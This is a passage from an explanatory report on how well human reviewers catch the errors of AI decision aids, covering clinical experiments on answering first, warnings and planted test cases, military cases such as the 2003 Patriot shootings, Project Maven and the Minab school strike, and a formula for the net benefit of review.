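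None of these studies tested the whole procedure, which would be slow. The physicians who used CORA had 16 questions to answer in an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes each, with the passages already on the screen and the relevant sentences highlighted. Ashoo asks why anyone would use the model if checking its answer means redoing the work. A reasonable compromise is to reserve all four steps for answers that would change the patient's treatment, especially those that contradict what the doctor had already concluded.

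## Arranging the review so that experts notice more

Whoever sets up a case review decides when the expert sees the model's answer, how the software words it and what the expert is told about the model's record. They also decide whether anyone measures the reviewers' performance or monitors the overall results. Researchers have tested several of these choices, though often on students or members of the public.

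### Answering before the model does

The physicians who tested CORA, the dermatology assistant, had to choose an answer before they saw the model's. This form of cognitive forcing is meant to give people an answer of their own to compare with the model's. Other forms make them wait for the advice or ask for it.

The best-known result in its favour comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

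| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without any AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so it must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply that they got about 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. If so, forcing raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a more accurate model if following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

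Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital shouldn't choose an arrangement based only on which one its staff prefer.

Specialists showed a much smaller effect. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered before seeing the AI's output were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw it from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. The study was too small to establish differences of this size.

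The radiologists who answered first changed their minds in only 5% of cases where the AI disagreed with them, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. So answering first may protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general.

### The heart-sound trial

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) found no benefit in a trial with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, with a visual display of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

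The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and 0% for the last ten. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first and could then revise their answer.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong, so 58% is also their detection rate for that block. The detection rate was 52% with cognitive forcing and 65% without. The groups were small and individual scores varied widely, so this gap could be due to chance (a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 27 points). But the trial found no evidence that forcing helped.

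The forcing group's first answers help explain the decline. Their accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had probably not become harder. Participants were replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

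Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said unprompted that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed.

In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the bad advice. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. Nobody had a patient to examine, unlike the intensive-care doctors who rejected most unsafe doses.

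In both the meal and heart-sound experiments, people who answered first still did worse with a faulty AI than they would have alone. The results differed on whether requiring people to answer first was better than showing them the advice immediately, possibly because a person who looks at a meal again can see the ingredient that the AI overlooked, whereas a faint heart murmur leaves more room for doubt. Requiring a first answer may help most when the reviewer can be sure of it.

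### Separate assessments by doctor and machine

In another arrangement, the doctor and the model assess the case separately, and the model then compares the two assessments. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to list agreements and disagreements and to criticise each diagnosis. The physicians could then discuss the case with the model.

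Physicians scored 75% on written cases with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's opinion first. When they saw it afterward, their scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

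When the AI went second, its assessment was not really independent, because it had already received the physician's answers. In a sample of those cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. The obvious remedy is to have the doctor and the model each complete an assessment before either receives the other's. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) suggests much the same safeguard but does not test it.

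The trial measured the quality of diagnoses, not how many wrong outputs physicians caught. The AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so they could have gained much of their improvement by adopting its answers.

### Orders, descriptions and warnings

The wording of advice can also affect how closely people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians to respond to calls about men in a mental health crisis. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. A deliberately biased model recommended calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

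Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others saw only a flag for risk of violence. The table shows how much the model's output changed the odds that a clinician would call the police. A value of 1 means no effect.

| | Sound model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Descriptive flag | 1.57 | 0.87 (not significant) |

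If 30% of clinicians would call the police anyway, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises the share to about 55%.

Clinicians who saw the biased instructions became more likely to call the police for African-American men (odds ratio 1.54) and Muslim men (1.49). Those who saw biased flags or had no AI showed no significant difference by race or religion. The flags' descriptive wording seems to have let clinicians rely more on their own judgment. It also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, which is a disadvantage if the model is usually right. A diagnostic tool could similarly report "opacity in the left lower lung" instead of "treat for pneumonia", though the experiment did not test this.

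Warning people that the AI can err is even easier, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which students and online participants judged whether most cells in invented tissue samples were dark or light. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample, which made up a sixth of the total. The table gives participants' error rates on those samples while the AI was on.

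| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| 2: general warning that AI can be biased or wrong | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| 3: same general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, another group was told that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This group made errors 20% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the rate with the "20% wrong" message. Telling people how often the recommendations are wrong could plausibly work better than telling them how often they are correct, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

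In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, even though the task was easy. More than 80% of participants in both AI groups said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate quite accurately, but they still followed the AI on many of the samples it misjudged. A more useful warning might name the kind of case where the model fails, if an audit has found one.

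### Training reviewers

There is little direct evidence that training helps experts catch a model's errors. In the trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI-literacy training, the physicians remained vulnerable to such errors, but there was no untrained group to compare them with. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures used during diagnosis, such as checklists, improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about biases did.

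Practice on the model's actual mistakes seems more promising than general lessons about AI. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw a system fail early were less inclined to follow its advice, although a bad first impression can also make people reject good advice. Many introductions to a new tool probably make people more inclined to trust it, since demonstrations tend to show it working. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build the system's credibility.

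### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In most experiments on wrong advice, the model errs more often than a good model in a hospital would. Research on visual search suggests that each error is easier to miss when errors are rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening, bringing the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the department had missed.

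The two settings differed in other ways, but the result fits many laboratory experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The shifts were largest in the smaller studies, so the average may overstate the effect.

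Demanding more evidence is often reasonable. Suppose a radiologist notices something odd about a model's output, and this kind of oddity is nine times as common when the model is wrong as when it is right. Then

odds that the model is wrong = odds before noticing × 9

If the model is wrong half the time, the odds of an error are 1 to 1 before the radiologist notices anything, and the probability of an error afterward is 90%. If the model is wrong once in 100 cases, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the probability rises to only about 8%, so overriding the model would be a mistake 11 times out of 12. A sensible radiologist lets the output stand, and some errors get through. When errors are rare, it's better to give reviewers an easy way to follow up a weak suspicion, such as a colleague's second look, than to make them choose between accepting and overriding.

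*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how well people catch rare model errors. Online participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated model drew a box around each T it had supposedly found. When the model was very accurate, participants became less likely to notice its errors. They also found it harder to catch a missed T than a false alarm. The box around a false alarm shows the reviewer where to look, but a missed target could be anywhere in the image. The same probably applies to a tumor that a model fails to mark.

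### Planted test cases

A department can't learn its detection rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. It can estimate the rate by planting cases with known answers, as Evans and colleagues did. To test the review of a model, it would do roughly the following:

1. Collect old cases with confirmed diagnoses, some with a wrong model output and some with a right one.
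2. Give them fictitious patient details and add them to the normal workload, slowly enough that reviewers don't come to expect them.
3. Block the resulting reports from official records, and tell the reviewer about the test after the decision.
4. Calculate the detection rate from the planted wrong outputs and the false override rate from the planted right ones.

The radiologists in the routine screening caught 35 of 50 planted cancers, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 81%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in a department. Each radiologist saw only seven or eight planted cases, about half of them with cancer, so we can learn very little about individuals from the results. Measuring one person's detection rate would take much longer or require planting more cases, which could make reviewers unusually alert.

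Airports already do this routinely. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one of these images. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

Planted cases may also improve detection. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, students searched for rare letters, and planted targets with feedback helped them find more of the real ones. But when all the planted targets were one letter, students got no better at finding another rare letter. A hospital that plants only errors caused by chest drains may therefore make its staff better at catching those errors but overestimate how well they catch others.

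The evidence that planted cases improve detection is less consistent than the evidence for using them to measure performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), only one of seven earlier remedies for missed rare targets worked. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. The students in Becker's experiments made very few false alarms with or without planted targets.

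Feedback on ordinary cases could even be harmful. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every case, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that no target was there.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on a model for years may lose some of the skill they need to check it. The main clinical evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Schlicker and colleagues cite for the risk of deskilling. After endoscopists at several centres began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, they found adenomas less often in colonoscopies done without the AI than they had before its introduction. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the decline. The result is still a concern for hospitals that rely on staff to notice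 when such a system fails.

People can also learn a model's mistakes. In the third tissue-sample experiment, Vicente and Matute switched the AI off and had everyone continue alone. Participants who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples it had always got wrong, while those who had never used it misclassified 6%. Warned participants misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from either figure. The warning may therefore have done more to preserve people's own judgment than to help them resist the AI while it was on.

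Schlicker and colleagues found that cognitive forcing didn't help their participants catch errors, but they suggest it could help preserve skill because people keep practising the diagnosis. This is plausible, but they didn't test it in their trial, and cognitive forcing takes extra time. A hospital could instead schedule regular sessions without the model, which would also show whether its staff's unaided accuracy was declining.

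### Monitoring pooled results

Some faults are almost impossible for one person to notice. Suppose a new scanner doubles a model's rate of false alarms, from 5% to 10%. A radiologist who reviews 20 cases a week would expect false alarms to rise from one a week to two. At the old rate, there was already a 26% chance of two or more in any week, so seeing two is weak evidence of a fault. If 50 such radiologists pooled their results, the expected weekly total would rise from 50 to 100 in 1,000 cases. Chance would normally move that total by only about seven in either direction, so the fault would be obvious within a week.

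Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect such changes, using tools that track shifts in disease rates and patient groups. They did not test this monitoring, but their results support the idea. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and participants' final answers were right 58% of the time, so they disagreed with the AI in 58% of cases. The published accuracy figures imply that they disagreed in at most 29% of cases in the first block. Counting disagreements would therefore have shown that the rate at least doubled, although only six participants mentioned a decline in the AI's performance.

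This is another reason to have reviewers answer before they see the model's answer. Their first answers can't be influenced by the model, so how often the model disagrees with them is a clearer warning sign than how often reviewers finally override it. A hospital could record these disagreements automatically and break them down by scanner, ward and age group, since a fault that affects only one group may hardly change the total.

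Counting disagreements won't reveal every fault. A shortcut present from the first day causes no sudden change in the disagreement rate, and reviewers who make the same mistakes as the model won't disagree with it. To find those faults, someone has to compare the model's outputs with later evidence such as biopsies. That evidence can also be misleading if the model's output influenced who got a biopsy, because a cancer that both the model and the reviewer missed may go undiagnosed for years. Checking a small random sample of the cases that everyone considered normal would reveal some of these errors sooner.

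## Military operators and intelligence analysts

Military units often cannot check a model's predictions against what was actually there, as a hospital can with later biopsies. An analyst who labels a building in a satellite image a weapons store may never learn what was inside, and a strike can destroy the evidence. Some predictions have clearer outcomes. *Raven Sentry* describes a learned model that helped US intelligence analysts in Afghanistan warn of attacks on district and provincial centres. But if guards respond to a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been false, or the attackers may have changed their plans.

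Military reviewers, unlike radiologists, also face an enemy who tries to deceive them. Suppose a model recognises missile launchers partly by the fresh tyre tracks around them. An enemy who discovers this can sweep away the tracks, or make new ones around a dummy launcher. A shortcut that caused few errors in testing could then cause many in use.

Many military decisions also allow only minutes or seconds, and secrecy keeps most evaluations unpublished. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) notes that Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Maven began in 2017 as a way to analyse drone video and now helps commanders choose targets. Much of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from journalists.

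### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Some of the most detailed public evidence concerns the Patriot, a US ground-based system that shoots down missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The system classified targets by rules that people had programmed, not with a learned model, so these cases are evidence about how operators handle a machine's wrong answers, but not about how well they catch spurious correlations.

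On 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, gives roughly this sequence:

1. Patriot's computer compared the Tornado's flight path with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The Tornado's descent met them.
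2. The battery sent the aircraft a coded query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe). The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power, a fault the cockpit may not have displayed.
3. The battery could not try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.
4. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

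The symbol was the computer's conclusion, which Patriot operators see as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew's main check was the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, but the computer already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the check could not reveal the mistake.

The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought that picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real. *Probe Says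 Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules.

Two days later, SpaceNews reports, a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. The following week, a Patriot hit a US Navy jet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

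The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of all alarms would be false.

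The Board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, since the crew could already have held their fire but had little evidence that they should. An audit of the criteria before the war would have been more likely to save it. The criteria were readable rules, and the British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter, based on the known Iraqi threat. An officer with a week to compare them with the flight paths of returning aircraft might well have noticed the problem.

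Operators can also do harm by rejecting a correct output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

### Learned models in new conditions

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition model. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model first worked with data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then received data from a second sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the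 time", although its confidence was 90%.

An operator who believed the stated confidence would have expected one error in ten outputs but got seven or eight. A unit that sent only low-confidence outputs to an analyst would have missed most of these errors. Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor and the number of missiles had changed as well as the angle, and Simpson gave only rough figures.

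Maven's models had similar problems in new locations. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the programme, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In the Philippines, the models may have been using the background as a shortcut, like the classifier that failed on landbirds beside a lake, or they may never have learned to pick out a person against leaves.

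The most widely quoted comparison of Maven with people comes from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's rate falling to about 30% in snow. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites the same comparison. The models have probably improved since then. The comparison also has no figure for soldiers in snow, so it doesn't show by how much they would have outperformed Maven there. And a soldier who recognises tanks well alone may do worse after seeing a wrong label, as people did in many of the clinical experiments.

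Users' reactions to Maven have varied widely. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Even after it became more helpful, more than half of its detections were wrong. Years later, an officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could reflect automation bias, or most of the detections could have been easy and correct, and only a count of the wrong detections accepted could show which.

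SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) criticises US intelligence and defence organisations for still relying mainly on human analysts to interpret imagery, though SCSP is an advocacy body that wants faster AI adoption.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

Many introductions to machine learning include a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well on photographs kept out of training but failed on new ones. Eventually someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on sunny days and the others on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

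This story is probably a legend. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no first-hand report of the failed project. The versions differ in the country, the decade and the number of photographs, and in some the network learned the time of day instead. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of AI, already called the story a legend when they told it in 1992.

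The tank story may have come from a real conversation. Researchers worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about such a network and pointing out that the picture with tanks was sunny and the one without was cloudy. If that is the story's origin, the weather explanation was a listener's suspicion rather than the finding of a failed test. The story still describes a real danger, but the pneumonia and COVID-19 models are better examples because their developers published the data.

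### Experiments on trust in automated identification

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who were members of the public rather than soldiers. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

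People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as distrust among beginners, over-reliance among people with slight knowledge, and better judgment among the well informed.

But switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of five untimed practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who is persuadable than of who is biased.

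The later study by Kahn and colleagues suggests that military personnel do this task differently from other people, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
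|---|---|---|
| Right in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. They also switched more often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested (8.5%) than when testing was unfinished (4.6%), while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. This fits the idea that military education helps, but the cadets took part three years after the public and may have differed in other ways.

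Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. They conclude that both groups rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. The numbers don't support this well. About half the advice was correct, so 44% of these rounds is nearly 90% of those with correct advice. A share that high probably includes many rounds in which people were already right and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

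Better evidence of reluctance comes from serving personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting aid. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes its main finding of "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion, which helps only if the recommendations are right, since a reviewer who accepts more of them may also let more errors through.

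One reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because researchers were watching. The reader contrasted the result with reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged suspected militants in Gaza. Its operators supposedly approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds are probably wrong. Neither the experiment nor the press reports show how often Israeli operators catch a wrong target.

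In experiments described in an Australian Army Research Centre article, AI input did not detectably improve or worsen people's decisions. Participants seemed confident enough in what they could see for themselves. The article warns against concluding that such tools will have no effect in real operations.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools and human staff planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each plan, reviewing all ten would take 50 minutes, longer than the staff took to write theirs. The AI's speed advantage therefore depends on how quickly someone can find the bad plans.

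The most serious recent case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on the country. A US military investigation preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), which puts the death toll at 175 or more. A UN mission counted 157. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved.

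Press accounts point first to old data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The United States had classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

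Maven may have passed the error on. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays more of Bloomberg's account, in which officials involved in the internal review blamed outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The newsletter's headline mentions only AI, though the officials gave several causes.

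If these accounts are right, the error came from the database, not from a shortcut or random mistake by a model. A careful person using the same database could have reached the same conclusion. As with the Patriot crew, checking the recommendation against the data behind it would only have confirmed it. A reviewer would have needed a recent image or the analyst's note to catch the error.

Looking for such evidence takes time. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If each target took half an hour to check, checking them all would take 500 hours, which would fill an eight-hour shift for more than 60 people. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to a human operator because the risk to civilians is too high. This protects civilians only if the operator has enough time and information to find a mistake.

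### What carries over from clinical studies

The value of independent evidence seems to be the clinical finding that transfers best to military review. Doctors who had examined a simulated patient rejected most unsafe doses, and emergency doctors caught most additions that conflicted with a child's record. The Patriot crew had no such evidence, and the reviewers at Minab apparently did not use the evidence that existed. A military reviewer probably needs a source that the machine did not use, such as a second sensor or a neighbouring unit's radar picture.

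Testing a model at another hospital is also much like testing a military model in new terrain or weather. A unit that takes a model from desert to jungle should first test it on labelled images of the jungle, and should test it again when conditions change, such as when it snows. Planted test cases should work for image analysts too, since archives contain old images whose contents were later confirmed. Airport screeners already review planted images under time pressure.

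Clinicians missed about two thirds of a model's errors in both the melanoma and the CORA experiments, but we can't use that figure to predict how many false targets an analyst would miss. The direction of the bias may also differ, since Israeli personnel were reluctant to follow a targeting aid. General warnings about AI errors could make such users reject more good advice.

Methods that need time are also hard to transfer. A crew with one minute can't follow up a weak suspicion by asking a colleague to reread the case. For decisions this fast, most of the review has to happen beforehand, by auditing the rules or model and limiting where operators may use them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey says that when a system has a narrow use, operators can still have a good intuition about what its results should look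 like.

Clinical studies do not show how well reviewers catch errors caused by deliberate deception. Researchers choose the cases in those studies, whereas an enemy will look for cases that both the model and the reviewer get wrong. A detection rate measured on ordinary images could therefore be far too optimistic. To get a more realistic rate, a military would have to assign its own team to try to fool both the model and the reviewer with decoys and camouflage, and count how often the team succeeds.

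## Calculating how much oversight a given harm calls for

Whether a hospital or a military unit should review every output depends on how many errors reviewers catch, how many correct outputs they overturn, how much their time costs, and how much harm each kind of mistake does, since one kind may do far more than another. A short formula combines these quantities.

### The net benefit of a review

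net benefit per case = e × d × H − (1 − e) × f × h − c

- e is the error rate, the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. The share that are correct is 1 − e.
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- H is the harm averted by correcting a wrong output.
- f is the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.
- h is the harm caused by changing a correct output.
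- c is the cost of the review, including the reviewer's time and any delay to the patient.

H, h and c need a common unit, which could be money, minutes or the harm of one unnecessary biopsy.

Suppose a model clears 10,000 scans as free of cancer and is wrong on 5% of them. A radiologist reviews every scan and catches 35% of the errors. These numbers are invented, but the 35% is close to the 34% detection rate in both the melanoma and CORA experiments.

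| | 2% of correct outputs overturned | 1% of correct outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 175 | 175 |
| Errors missed | 325 | 325 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 190 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 515 | 420 |

With a false override rate of 2%, review increases the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 515. At 1%, it reduces the number to 420. Small changes in this rate matter so much because it applies to 9,500 correct outputs. The rate was 18% in the melanoma experiment and about 10% in the CORA experiment, although those models were wrong more often, so the reviewers had more reason to override them.

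Review also becomes less useful as the model improves. If the model were wrong on only 1% of the scans, the same radiologist would correct 35 errors and overturn 198 correct outputs. At a 2% false override rate, review reduces wrong decisions only if the model is wrong on more than about 5.4% of scans.

### When one mistake is worse than another

So far the example has counted all mistakes equally. But the model's errors here are missed cancers, while the radiologist's wrong overrides lead to unnecessary biopsies. Most people would consider a missed cancer worse.

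Medical researchers use decision curve analysis to work out how much worse one kind of error is than another. For example, they ask how high the risk of cancer would have to be for a patient to choose a biopsy. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), a man who would have a biopsy at a risk of 20% or more, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, the ratio of the first harm to the second is (1 − p)/p, where p is the lowest risk at which the patient would choose a biopsy.

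*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (October 2026) uses thresholds from 5% to 30% to judge when a model should send a sample to an expert. These correspond to ratios from 19 down to 2.33. The table applies them to the scans, with a false override rate of 2%. It gives the net benefit as unnecessary biopsies avoided, before subtracting anything for the review itself.

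| Harm of a missed cancer, in unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit over 10,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 1 | −15 |
| 2.33 | +218 |
| 4 | +510 |
| 19 | +3,135 |

At a ratio of 4, reviewing a scan is worthwhile if the burden of the review is less than about a twentieth of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy.

Review becomes harmful overall if the model's 10,000 outputs all recommend a biopsy, because the model's errors are then unnecessary biopsies and a wrong override means a missed cancer. With the same rates and a ratio of 4, the harm equals 585 unnecessary biopsies. A hospital could therefore let one radiologist order a biopsy that the model did not recommend, but require a second opinion before anyone cancels one that the model recommended.

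A larger H does not necessarily raise d. The junior clinicians who checked GPT-4o's text caught no more errors when the stakes were higher.

### Choosing which cases to review

An organisation can also review only some outputs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives a rule for this. Suppose an output has a probability q of being correct, an error costs L, and a reviewed output still has a probability r of being wrong. Review lowers the expected loss if

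q < 1 − r − c/L

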